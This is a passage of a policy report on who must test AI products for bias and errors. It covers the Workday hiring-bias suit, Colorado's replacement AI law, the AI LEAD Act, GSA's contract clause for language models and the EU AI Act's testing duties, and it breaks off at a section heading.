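- In May 2025 the court provisionally let applicants aged 40 or over pursue the age claim together. They had met only a "low bar", according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025).
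- In January 2026 Workday argued that federal age discrimination law does not protect job applicants against disparate impact, citing two appeal courts that had agreed, as HR Dive reported. The judge allowed the claims anyway.
- In June 2026 she refused to remove claims under California law, and in July she refused to let Workday appeal immediately on the age question, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

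As of early December, the July decision was the latest significant ruling. On 10 November Workday asked the judge to stop the applicants from suing as a group, and she will hear its arguments on 9 March 2027. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes the filings. More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim, and Workday says the proposed wider classes could include millions. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge" and argues that there is no evidence its AI features scored most of the 15,000.

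The filings and rulings reported so far do not establish who, if anyone, tested these features for bias, but they do show why the question is difficult. The applicants challenge three features, which Workday says two companies built and trained on different data. Each employer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them. If the configuration matters as much as Workday implies, a test by Workday would not be enough, and each employer would need to test its own set-up. If the features behave much the same everywhere, Workday could test them once for all its customers and would have little excuse for not doing so.

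Counting how many older applicants the software marked down would also require data on their ages. According to Workday, the records the applicants obtained for the case contain no ages, so their expert did not analyse age. Workday could instead submit pairs of invented CVs that differed only in the year of graduation and compare the scores. An employer could do the same with its own settings, if its contract allowed it.

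Workday points out that applicants reported in their declarations the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had enabled a challenged feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This is weak evidence that the features are harmless, because most job applications end in rejection or silence. A test would need to measure whether older applicants advance less often than equally qualified younger ones when a feature is on.

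The FTC did not accept that Rite Aid, as a buyer, could leave accuracy to its vendor. In the Workday case, the court has so far not accepted that responsibility for discrimination falls only on the vendor's customers. If both views prevail, vendors and buyers will both have a reason to test, and neither can rely on a contract to avoid it.

### Colorado's law and the AI LEAD Act

Legislators have also tried to divide these duties in advance. In 2024 Colorado passed the first broad state law on AI, which imposed a duty of care on developers and deployers of high-risk systems and required impact assessments. After complaints that the law was too burdensome, and a lawsuit by the AI company xAI, the state replaced it in May 2026, before those duties took effect (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026). The new law covers automated systems that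 materially influence decisions about jobs, loans, housing and similar matters (Colorado General Assembly, *Senate Bill 26-189*, 2026).

The *AI LEAD Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025), a federal bill that Senators Durbin and Hawley introduced in September 2025, would apply product liability law to AI systems in general. It goes further on contract terms than Colorado's law does.

| | Colorado's new law | AI LEAD Act |
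| --- | --- | --- |
| Status in early December 2026 | Signed; applies to decisions from 1 January 2027 | Not passed |
| Testing before use | Not required | Not required, but "design" includes testing, so careless testing could make a developer liable |
| What the developer must tell others | Known limitations and risks, instructions for monitoring, and notice of material updates | Adequate instructions and warnings about foreseeable risks |
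| Contract terms it voids | Indemnities that cover a party's own unlawful discrimination | Waivers of rights and terms that "unreasonably" limit liability |
| Who can sue under it | The state attorney general | Federal and state attorneys general, individuals and groups |

Under Colorado's law, a court that finds illegal discrimination must divide the fault between developer and deployer. If an employer and a software vendor together owe rejected applicants $1 million, and the court puts 70% of the fault on the vendor, the vendor bears $700,000. A clause that makes the employer repay the vendor is void, which gives the vendor a stronger reason to test. The ban on such clauses does not apply if the employer used the product in a way the vendor never intended and the vendor had supplied the required documents.

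The documents are useful to a deployer that wants to test. A vendor must give notice of any update that it knows, or should know, is likely to materially affect the system's performance in its intended use. This duty is broader than the promise in OpenAI's standard terms. But a vendor must disclose only *known* limitations, and a vendor that has done little testing knows of few. The repealed law's impact assessments would have given companies a more direct reason to look for limitations.

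Model developers can often stay outside Colorado's law, partly by adding a clause to their usage policies. The law excludes a general chatbot if its usage policy forbids using it for consequential decisions and nobody markets or intends it for that use. The law also exempts most healthcare organisations from its main duties, so it would do little for the hospital with the note summariser.

In May, xAI's lawsuit could still have delayed enforcement of the new law. The court had barred the attorney general from enforcing the old law or its replacement over anything that happened up to 14 days after the court's ruling on xAI's request for an injunction.

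The AI LEAD Act would make it unlawful for a developer to use its contract with a deployer to unreasonably limit its liability for careless testing of its model. The developer could still decline to promise accurate output. The bill does not define "unreasonably", and lawyers would argue over whether a cap of one year's fees is unreasonable. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section* confirms that the rule would also cover terms that companies impose on consumers.

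The bill is surprisingly lenient toward deployers. A deployer that did not substantially modify or intentionally misuse the product could have the case against it dismissed, provided that the developer was in court and able to pay. A shop that merely failed to test its facial recognition might escape liability under the bill, although the FTC could presumably still pursue it. If the developer were insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the deployer would be liable in its place, so buyers would have more reason to check a vendor's finances than its software.

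The bill went to committee the day it was introduced, according to BillTrack50's *US S2937*, and PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act* lists it as "Introduced". It will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

In a more recent proposal, Senators Hawley and Murphy want to make both developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking incidents, Graham (2026) reports in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*. A Senate draft from September would give AI companies a duty of care but override state AI laws, Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Depending on its final wording, the override could remove Colorado's rule on indemnities.

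### Whether liability comes too late

A serious objection to relying on regulators and courts to get products tested is that they act late. When the FTC sued Rite Aid, the company was bankrupt and had stopped using facial recognition more than three years earlier. Mobley's case will be four years old when the judge considers whether the applicants can sue together, and nobody has yet ruled on whether the software discriminates. Blycha and colleagues complain that courts answer questions about AI agents slowly and only after the event. They want software that checks an agent's legal authority before the agent acts, but that check would not by itself show whether a hiring tool is biased.

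Few victims will sue, because a rejected applicant rarely learns whether software scored her. Workday is now using this lack of evidence against the people who did come forward. This weakens the incentive to test. If a proper bias test costs $50,000, an undetected bias would cost applicants $2 million, and the chance of anyone proving it in court is 2%, the employer's expected liability is $40,000. A company that cares only about money would skip the test, even if it were certain that the bias existed.

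But a single case can influence many companies. A lawyer who works with shops on facial recognition can now cite the FTC's complaint when advising clients to ask for accuracy results, run a measured pilot and record false matches. Colorado's law should also make some victims easier to find, because employers will have to tell rejected applicants within 30 days what role the software played.

Liability also gives companies little guidance on what to test. The complaint against Rite Aid lists what the company failed to do, but it does not specify an acceptable rate of false matches. A careful shop would have to choose a rate and hope that a regulator agreed. A contract can be more exact. The vendor could promise a maximum rate on the shop's own photographs, and the shop could withhold payment until a pilot showed that the system met it.

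A law can require testing in advance. New York City's, for example, requires an independent bias audit of hiring software before employers use it. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports penalties of up to $1,500 a day for violations, but a state audit in December 2025 found fault with the city's enforcement. If employers don't expect to be inspected, the law gives them little additional reason to pay for an audit.

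## The US government's contract clause for language models

The US government buys enough to write its own contract terms, while a small hospital usually has to accept the supplier's. The General Services Administration (GSA), which sets up contracts that other federal agencies can buy from, has written a standard clause for purchases of large language models. The clause gives agencies the right to run their own safety tests on what they buy. OpenAI's standard terms, by contrast, forbid "unsolicited safety testing".

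Clause 552.239-7001 took effect on 19 October 2026. According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, it covers chatbots, agents, document tools and similar products if a language model is a material feature and handles government data. It does not normally cover a model that a contractor uses only internally. For example, if a consultancy uses its own chatbot to help write a report for an agency, the agency generally gets no right to test the chatbot, even though the chatbot's errors could end up in the report.

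GSA issued the clause as a *class deviation*, a departure from its own purchasing regulations for a whole class of contracts. A deviation lasts until GSA rescinds it or writes it into the regulations, according to a memo by GSA's senior procurement executive, Koses (2026), *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275*. Contracting officers, who sign contracts for the government, must use the clause in new solicitations and may add it to existing contracts. GSA still plans a formal rulemaking with public comment, so the wording could change again.

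Two memoranda from the White House's Office of Management and Budget influenced the drafts. M-25-22, from April 2025, covers how agencies buy AI and includes a policy of buying American products. M-26-04, from December 2025, covers how agencies should carry out an executive order that allows them to buy only language models that follow "unbiased AI principles". Much of the argument over the clause was about these two policies and had little to do with testing.

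### What the government can test

Suppose a hospital run by the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) buys the note summariser under a contract with this clause. The hospital may run automated tests on the tool as its own doctors use it. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the tests may cover bias, truthfulness, safety and any other factor the government chooses. For example, the hospital could put 1,000 invented patient files with known allergies through the tool and count how often it omits an allergy.

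The supplier must make its best efforts to provide the tools and interfaces for such tests. If the summariser cannot accept files automatically, someone would have to paste them in by hand, which would take about 33 hours at two minutes a file. The March draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), required the supplier to provide the tools. GSA weakened this duty in the final version, although testing the deployed product may be impossible without the supplier's help.

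Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, a blog post on technology management, goes through the provisions on testing and model changes. Together with Will's and Wiley's accounts, it shows which terms are firm:

| Term in the final clause | How firm it is |
| --- | --- |
| The government may run its own tests on the deployed system | A right, with no duty to use it |
| The supplier provides tools and interfaces for those tests | Best efforts |
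| The supplier reports a material change that weakens guardrails or performance within seven days of identifying it | Firm duty |
| The supplier gives access to a replacement model for 30 days (major version) or 15 days (minor version) before the old one goes | Reasonable efforts |
| The supplier reports that another company is retiring the model within five business days of hearing about it | Firm duty |
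| The supplier gives access to that company's replacement as soon as it is available | Best efforts |
| The supplier reports a material violation of the clause within 72 hours | Firm duty |

All the supplier's firm duties in the table are reporting duties. Where the government needs working access to a system, the supplier only has to try to provide it. American lawyers often treat "best efforts" as more demanding than "reasonable efforts", but under either standard a supplier can fail to provide access without breaking the contract. An agency that must have access would need a firmer promise in its own order. The March draft expressly let agencies and suppliers revise the terms on model changes for a particular order.

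The seven-day notice covers any material change that materially increases bias, weakens safety guardrails or behavioural constraints, or makes the output less accurate or useful. Under its standard terms, OpenAI promises notice only of a material loss of functionality. The government's supplier must also describe the change, its purpose, how it evaluated the change and any negative effects it found. An agency therefore gets some information about the supplier's testing without asking for it.

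As Zava points out, the notice may come too late to prevent harm, because the seven days start when the supplier identifies the problem. Suppose the summariser's maker updates the model on 1 June and the share of allergies it omits rises from 1% to 3%. The maker measures this on 20 July and tells the hospital on 27 July. If the hospital summarises the notes of 500 patients a week, each with one allergy, the update has caused about 80 extra omissions by then. If the maker never measures omissions, it may never owe a notice. Colorado's new law is stricter on this point, since it also covers updates whose effects a vendor should have known about.

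The evaluation period for a replacement model could prevent a gap like the one between the hospital's March checks and its June model. While both models are running, the hospital can compare their omissions on the same files and raise any problem before the supplier withdraws the old model. But the clause does not require the supplier to keep the old model if the new one does badly, so the hospital may have to stop using the tool or find another supplier.

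For agents, the supplier must provide a summary of the steps the system took, including which model handled a request, what sources the system retrieved and whether human reviewers had access. Administrators must be able to get this summary through a documented API. The summary has to cover only steps that the system performs and records, and under the clause it is "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning".

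None of these terms requires anyone to test the summariser for missing allergies before doctors use it. The March draft came somewhat closer by asking suppliers to make commercial efforts to evaluate outputs regularly against verified facts, and to share their test methods and known limitations on request. But suppliers were only asked to share existing documentation, so one that had run few tests would have had little to provide.

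### Sellers that do not control the model

Many companies that sell AI to the government use another company's model. Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause* gives the example of a 200-person company that sells the VA a document analysis tool. The company accesses the model through an API, on click-through terms it cannot negotiate. Under the March draft, it would have been responsible for the model developer's compliance with the entire clause.

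The final clause still makes the *prime contractor*, the company that signs with the government, responsible for complying with it. But the prime contractor now only has to use its best efforts when choosing and overseeing subcontractors. It can use flow-down clauses, written statements from subcontractors and records of its own checks to show compliance. A prime contractor that made serious inquiries but received a false answer is therefore in a better position than it would have been in March.

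The seller must include the clause in its contracts with subcontractors that handle government data and design, develop, deploy or operate the model. For example, if the summariser sends patients' notes to a model developer through an API, the developer is handling government data, so the summariser's maker needs the developer to accept the clause. If the developer refuses, the maker has to find another model, give up the sale or sign a contract it cannot comply with.

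The clause overrides a contractor's conflicting terms of service, including terms that a buyer accepts by clicking or by using a website. A contractor's ban on attack tests would therefore not prevent the VA hospital from testing the summariser's safety. But a developer that never agreed to the clause could still enforce its API terms against the summariser's maker and suspend the maker's account over attack prompts that the hospital was entitled to send.

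A seller also cannot keep a model running after its developer retires it. The clause then requires the seller only to tell the agency within five business days and use its best efforts to get access to the replacement. The agency's time for testing therefore depends mainly on the developer.

Zava cites Anthropic's announcement on 30 September 2026 that it would retire one version of its Claude Sonnet 4.5 model on 30 November, 61 days later. A reseller that took all five business days to pass on the notice would have told its agency on 7 October, leaving 54 days. That is enough for a 30-day evaluation if the replacement is available promptly. If Anthropic had given only 14 days' notice, the agency could have been left with seven days without the reseller breaking the clause.

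If the summariser's maker instead downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own servers, the model's developer never handles government data, so the flow-down does not apply to the developer. Nvidia, which makes AI chips and publishes models, had argued for such a limit, writing that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship". The summariser's maker then decides when the model changes and can easily give the hospital 30 days with both the old and new versions. But the clause does not require the developer to tell anyone if it later discovers that the model is unsafe.

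### How the clause changed between drafts

GSA published the first draft on 6 March 2026 and a revised one on 17 June. It received more than 75 comments over the summer and released the final text in late September.

| | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Foreign AI | Banned | Screening for foreign ownership, based on risk | Rules on foreign control, which sellers need not pass down to fully open models |
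| Companies behind the seller | Seller responsible for their compliance | Duties for developers, operators, integrators and service providers | Duties only for subcontractors that handle government data |
| Political neutrality | "Unbiased AI principles" | Principles kept, without the reference to diversity, equity and inclusion | Mostly replaced by reasonable efforts at accuracy and objectivity |
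| Suspension | Until the supplier fixes performance problems | Until the supplier fixes performance problems | At any time |
| Seller's liability for the cost of removing a failed product | Reasonable costs, with no stated cap | Capped | Capped at 25% of the order |

The most contentious term in the March draft was that an AI system "must not refuse" to produce output or analysis because of its supplier's discretionary policies, although the supplier did not have to retrain the model. The law firm Ward & Berry objected in *Navigating the GSA's Proposed AI Procurement Clause* that GSA had not defined "discretionary policies". It also pointed out that developers build some safety mechanisms into a model during training, and that these are hard to separate out or disable.

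The refusal term came shortly after a dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department over whether a supplier's usage limits bind the government. The department reportedly gave Anthropic an ultimatum to let it use Claude for "all lawful purposes", while Anthropic wanted to keep its bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* recounts that the administration then ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The law firm thinks GSA clearly wrote the refusal term in response. A supplier whose limits prevail can leave forbidden uses out of its tests, as Google can with clinical uses of its API, but if the buyer's terms prevail, somebody needs to test the model for those uses.

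GSA removed the refusal requirement in June, according to *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause* (2026). This was sensible for safety testing, because a developer tests a model with its refusals in place, and the results may be of little use in judging the safety of a product whose buyer has had some refusals turned off.

Contractors also objected to being held responsible for companies they could not control. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement (2026), an association of firms that sell to the government, warned that burdensome requirements could drive companies out of the federal market and leave the government less secure. Ward & Berry thought it impractical for a prime contractor to verify independently what its suppliers told it.

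The June draft replaced the seller's general responsibility with duties for each role in the supply chain. These duties applied to companies that might not be party to the main contract, as Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026) explain in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*. Sellers could use flow-down clauses or attestations to show that they had checked these companies, according to Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026).

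That did not satisfy the contractors. In August, the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement argued in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) that most contractors integrate or use models but do not control them. PSC (2026), another contractors' association, welcomed some of the revisions but called the flow-down to developers of open-weight models unworkable. The software company Palantir wanted GSA to withdraw the rule. Microsoft and Nvidia also had serious objections, as Will (2026) reports in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*.

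GSA met many of these objections by tying the flow-down to government data and asking only for best efforts in vetting subcontractors. These changes make it easier for small companies to sell to the government. They also mean that if a seller properly requests a test result and the model developer withholds it, the agency may be unable to hold either company responsible.

The limit on removal costs favours suppliers too. Suppose an agency ends a $2 million order because the supplier broke the clause, and removing the product from its systems costs $800,000. The supplier owes at most $500,000 of that, so the agency pays at least $300,000. The cap does not apply to a patient's injury claim.

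GSA did strengthen its right to suspend a product. In both drafts, a suspension would last until the supplier had dealt with the performance problems. The final clause lets the government suspend use at any time, so the VA hospital could stop using the summariser as soon as it saw a worrying test result, without first proving a fault.

### Testing for "ideological content"

The March draft gave diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of an "ideological dogma" that AI systems must not favour. GSA dropped that example in June and removed most references to "unbiased AI principles" in the final version. Suppliers must instead make reasonable efforts to build and configure a model that prioritises accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity when users want facts. They must also ensure it acknowledges uncertainty.

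Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, greeted the change with "Hallelujah" (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*). She said the change reflected how unworkable the requirement was, both technically and contractually. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, expected the shorter version to do much less harm, but he warned that an administration with a political agenda could still interpret it broadly and pressure a vendor.

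The government also kept the right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said it was hard to criticise testing for bias. But she objected to putting bias in the same sentence as ideological content, a phrase that people could interpret very differently. She fears that officials will label some content ideological and then refuse to work with the company.

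Her concern is stronger if the tests are secret. Under the March draft, GSA did not have to disclose its test questions or methods, and it could choose whether to share the results with the supplier. The law firm Alston & Bird describes undisclosed benchmarks in the June draft too. Keeping the questions secret makes sense, because a developer that knows them can train its model to answer them. But a supplier that fails a secret test cannot tell whether its product has a real fault or an official disliked its answers.

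This matters less for missing allergies, because a pharmacist can check each one against the patient's file, and so can the supplier if it sees the case. No such record exists for ideological content. GSA could keep its live questions secret but publish its definition of ideological content, scoring rules and some old questions. Suppliers would know what the government was measuring, and outsiders could judge whether the test was fair.

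### A right to test and an actual test

By early December the clause had been in force for less than seven weeks. GSA had planned to add it to its largest set of standing contracts in early November, which would have left many agencies little time to use it. No test or suspension under the clause has become publicly known.

The government examined AI products before the clause took effect. GSA tested models itself, including xAI's Grok. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed 13 AI purchases and recommended that agencies collect and apply the lessons from them. GSA's tests of general models and a review of past purchases would not replace a test of the summariser on the VA hospital's own notes.

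An agency can use its new right only if it has test cases, a way to judge the answers and somebody to do the work. Zava writes that without your own tests, "an evaluation window is just a countdown". The VA hospital could spend the 30 days finding a clinician and gathering files, and lose the old model before comparing anything.

The VA's hospitals could share a test based on one set of invented patient files, but each would still need a smaller test with its own settings and records. Neither test is likely to happen unless someone is assigned to run it, and the clause doesn't require agencies to use their right to test.

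Another term could make it harder to investigate a harm after a contract ends. Unless the government directs otherwise in writing, the supplier must permanently delete government data and anything it developed specially for the government, including fine-tuned weights and backups. This protects confidential records. But if the VA hospital discovered a year later that the summariser had omitted allergies, nobody could rerun the fine-tuned model to find out how often this happened. The hospital could avoid this problem by directing the supplier in writing to keep a sealed copy of the weights for a fixed period.

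Private buyers can copy the useful parts of the clause. Zava recommends doing so when renewing a contract, and trying each right during a pilot. A hospital could ask the summariser's maker to let it call the replacement model and test the live product, and to produce the record of one agent's actions. A maker that cannot do these things before it is paid is unlikely to manage them during a forced change of model. A 25-bed hospital could join other small hospitals to ask for the same terms.

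## European rules on who must test and what contracts must say

The GSA clause binds only companies that sell language models to American agencies. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, also covers private buyers and applies to foreign companies that sell AI in the EU. It requires some companies to test their products and others to help them, and in some cases they must specify that help in a written contract. Suppose the note summariser's maker sells its tool to a hospital in Ireland.

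### How the AI Act divides testing

The Act distinguishes general-purpose models from *AI systems*, the products that contain them. Under the Act, the *provider* of a model or system is the company that develops and supplies it.

| Role in the Act | Main article | Duties related to testing | Apply from |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Provider of a general-purpose model | 53 | Document the model's testing and results, and give information to companies that build on it | 2 August 2025 |
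| Provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk | 55 | Also evaluate the model, including by attacking it | 2 August 2025 |
| Provider of a high-risk system | 9 | Test the system before sale, using measures and thresholds chosen in advance | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| Deployer of a high-risk system | 26 | Follow the instructions, supervise the system and monitor it | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |

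A deployer under the Act is an organisation or person "using an AI system under its authority" for professional purposes, according to Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on deployers*. This is narrower than the everyday meaning, which covers any company that puts AI in front of people. FoloToy would be a provider because it developed its talking bear and sold it under its own name. A hospital that built its own summariser would also be a provider, but one that buys the finished tool is a deployer in both senses.

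Only the most capable models carry *systemic risk*, which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Providers of these models must conduct and document adversarial testing, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*. This testing is meant to find very large-scale dangers, so it probably wouldn't cover a model's tendency to omit allergies from medical summaries.

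The duties of the summariser's maker depend on whether the tool is high-risk. The Act lists some high-risk uses, including recruitment and credit scoring. An AI system is also high-risk if it is a product, such as a medical device, that needs an outside safety assessment, or if it helps keep such a product safe. Under EU medical device law, software that informs decisions about treatment generally needs such an assessment, so a summariser sold to help doctors prescribe would probably be high-risk. If the maker sold it as an administrative aid instead, the Act might not require any test for missing allergies. The hospital should ask the maker to state the intended use in the contract, and check that it matches how doctors will use the tool.

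The EU AI Act gives the provider of a high-risk system a more definite duty to test than OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms give their customers. Those terms require only an evaluation. The Act does not set an acceptable rate of omissions, so the tool's maker would have to choose one in advance, decide how to measure it, and run the test before selling the tool.

In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with staff from the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo to turn the Act's requirements for a recruitment system into 94 checks and 488 questions. A company can answer some of the questions without the model developer's help, for example by removing a detail from a CV and seeing whether the applicant's score changes. Analysing how the model produced the score internally is much easier with an open model. Punzi and colleagues have not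 yet tested their questions with users.

### What reaches the maker and the hospital

Model developers must document their tests, but they can leave much of this documentation out of what they give the companies that build on their models. Punzi and colleagues explain that the detailed technical file is for regulators. The companies are entitled to a shorter set of information, such as how to integrate the model and where its training data came from. The Act says this information should give them a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations, but its minimum list does not include test results.

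A voluntary code of practice for model developers adds a standard documentation form. Punzi and colleagues find that the form largely follows the same division, so the summariser's maker could still lack evidence it needs for its own assessment. Developers of open-source models without systemic risk are exempt from both sets of documentation.

The hospital's duties start once it uses the tool. Under the original text in the European Commission's *Article 26*, a deployer must assign competent people to oversee a high-risk system, monitor it and keep its logs for at least six months. If the hospital has reason to think the tool presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must stop using the tool and tell the provider and the authorities. It must also ensure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative.

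None of this requires a local test before launch, though the experience with Epic's sepsis model showed that such testing is important. In IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, a consultant reports that many deployers wrongly treat compliance as "the vendor's job". They are close to right about testing before launch, but monitoring and record-keeping are plainly the deployer's job.

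The maker can change this through its instructions, which the hospital must legally follow. If the instructions require the hospital to compare 200 summaries with its own notes before launch, skipping the comparison could breach the Act as well as the contract. The requirement would produce a useful test at a hospital with enough staff, but at a 25-bed hospital it might only shift blame from the maker to the hospital. The hospital should therefore read the instructions before it signs the contract.

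Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, argues that duties should follow control, foreseeability, benefit and capability. The hospital controls how its doctors use the summariser and benefits from the time they save, but it may not be able to test the summariser. When these principles would assign the local test to different parties, the contract has to settle who does it.

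### When a buyer becomes a provider

Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, a deployer takes on a provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. If the Irish hospital bought a general office assistant and set it to rank emergency patients by urgency, it would become the provider of a high-risk system and have to test it.

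The original provider must then help. Amendments in July 2026 specified that this help can include technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and access "for testing and validation". Access is the most valuable if the original provider has done little testing, since it would know of few limitations. But the duty to help does not apply if the original provider clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. A ban on clinical use, like the one in Google's Gemini API terms, might have this effect.

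Under the EU AI Act, two companies may agree by contract that the original provider keeps its obligations even if the other company sells the system under its own brand. The Act does not provide for such an agreement when a company substantially modifies the system or gives it a high-risk purpose.

### When a fine-tuner becomes a model provider

Separate rules decide when a company that modifies a general-purpose model takes on the model developer's duties. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (18 July 2025), which are not binding on courts, set the threshold for the computing used in the modification at one third of that used to train the original model. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, most fine-tuning falls below this threshold.

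An example shows the size of the gap. A common estimate is that training takes six calculations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for every *token* (a word or part of a word) the model processes. Suppose the original developer trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. The summariser's maker then trains it further on 4,000 notes of 2,000 tokens each, going through them three times.

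| | Tokens processed | Calculations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original training | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10²³ |
| One third of the original training | 5 trillion | 2.4 × 10²³ |
| Fine-tuning on the notes | 24 million | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ |

The maker's fine-tuning uses about 1/208,000 of the threshold amount. To reach the threshold with notes of the same length, the maker would need about 833 million notes. According to Freshfields, a law firm, if a fine-tuner cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold becomes a third of 10²³ calculations, or a third of 10²⁵ for a model with systemic risk. The maker's fine-tuning is about 29,000 times smaller than even the lower of these.

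The threshold is easy to apply and spares small companies much paperwork, but it measures the amount of training rather than its effect, and a short training run can weaken a model's safeguards. Teichmann suggests looking at how far the model's behaviour has changed, or whether the fine-tuner has given it a high-risk use. Those criteria would match the danger better, but fine-tuners would have to test the model to find out whether the rules applied to them, and two testers might disagree.

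Even a company that crosses the threshold has to document only its own modification. A company below the threshold may still be the provider of a high-risk system, in which case it must test the finished product however little fine-tuning it did. The Act leaves the largest gap for fine-tuners that publish a model without selling a high-risk system, such as the research group that trained a model on medical textbooks. They may have no duty to check whether the new version still refuses dangerous requests.

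### The written agreement with suppliers

The provider of a high-risk system often depends on companies that the Act does not otherwise require to help with testing. Article 25(4) therefore requires a written agreement between the provider and any third party that supplies an AI system, model, tool, service, component or process for that system. The agreement must specify the information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance the provider needs to comply fully with the Act, based on the generally acknowledged state of the art.

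For the summariser, such an agreement could cover:

- the developer's results on summarising medical text, with the exact version of the model it tested
- access to a replacement model before the old one disappears
- permission to run attack tests on the summariser
- a named contact who must answer questions after an incident

These are examples of what the maker might reasonably need. Article 25(4) does not specify particular tests, a notice period or who pays for the work. A developer would find it hard to defend its ordinary terms as sufficient if they did not provide evidence that the maker needed and could not produce itself.

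Free and open-source tools, services, processes and components are exempt, but general-purpose models are not. The volunteer who wrote the hospital agent's calendar tool would therefore not have to sign anything, but a company that publishes an open model apparently would, even if Article 53 did not require it to provide documentation. This requirement is awkward because thousands of companies may download the model without contacting its developer.

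In *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, a paper for the Brussels research centre CERRE, Schnurr (2026) points out that a provider cannot sign an agreement with a supplier it cannot identify, or with one that does not know its product is in use. For example, an agent may choose a web service only while it is working, and that service's owner may never learn that a high-risk system called it. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the CERRE members that supported the series in which the paper appeared.

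Schnurr proposes passing information along existing contracts. If the summariser's maker bought access to the model through a cloud company, it would ask the cloud company for test results, and the cloud company would ask the developer. This is more practical than negotiating with every supplier. But Article 25(4) mentions only agreements with the high-risk system's provider, so it does not clearly oblige the developer to answer the cloud company. The cloud company would need its own contract with the developer to require this.

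He would also limit what suppliers must provide. A request would have to relate to a specific duty under the Act, and the more a component affected the system's risks, the more the provider could ask about it. The maker could ask for much more about the language model than about the calendar. For sensitive material, such as unfixed security flaws, a trusted third party could examine the evidence and report its conclusion to the maker. These limits are sensible because a supplier with thousands of customers could otherwise spend its time answering speculative questions.

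Schnurr's most contestable proposal would let suppliers avoid the duty by ruling out high-risk uses in their terms. Article 25(4) itself contains no such exclusion. Schnurr would ignore the exclusion if the supplier had marketed its product for high-risk uses or knowingly accepted them. A small software company should be able to decline work it never meant to support. But if the leading model developers all excluded high-risk uses, makers of high-risk products would have to negotiate special terms or find other models.

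His paper predates the final July 2026 amendments, which added "AI model" to the list of things a third party might supply. That addition makes it harder for model developers to argue that the paragraph does not cover them. During the negotiations, MLex's *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* reported a provisional agreement to make breaches of the cooperation duties punishable as well.

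The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees general-purpose models, may recommend standard terms for these agreements. It had not yet published any when Punzi and colleagues wrote their 2026 paper. The terms would be voluntary, but a small maker could at least cite them when a large developer offered less.

### Model clauses for public buyers

Public bodies that buy AI can copy a set of European contract clauses. The Community of Practice on Public Procurement of AI, a network of public buyers, published the first version in 2023 with the European Commission's support. A 2025 update has a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for other AI.

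The full version requires the supplier to test before delivery whether the system meets the clauses and whether the measures against its risks work. If the buyer asks, the supplier must also test the system in the buyer's environment. The supplier must document the tests, hand over the records, and cooperate with audits of whether it follows the clauses.

For the Irish hospital, the most useful term would be the requirement to test in its own environment. The maker would have to run the summariser on the hospital's systems, where unusual abbreviations or missing records might cause omissions that the maker's own tests did not reveal. The European clauses require the supplier to run this test, which suits a hospital without analysts, whereas the GSA clause only allows the buyer to run one.

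The clauses do not specify how many missing allergies are acceptable, so the hospital would have to add a limit. They also leave liability and payment to the rest of the contract. A supplier could promise thorough testing in one document and, in another, limit its liability for poor testing to a year's fees.

Unlike GSA's clause, the European ones are voluntary. The 2023 version was presented as a version to pilot, and there is little evidence that the clauses are used. Punzi and colleagues call them an emerging reference framework but do not cite a contract that contains them. They hope the clauses will reduce the imbalance between model developers and the companies that build on their models. That seems optimistic, because the clauses cover contracts between a public body and its supplier. The supplier would still have to persuade the developer to accept matching terms.

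### The delay to 2027 and 2028

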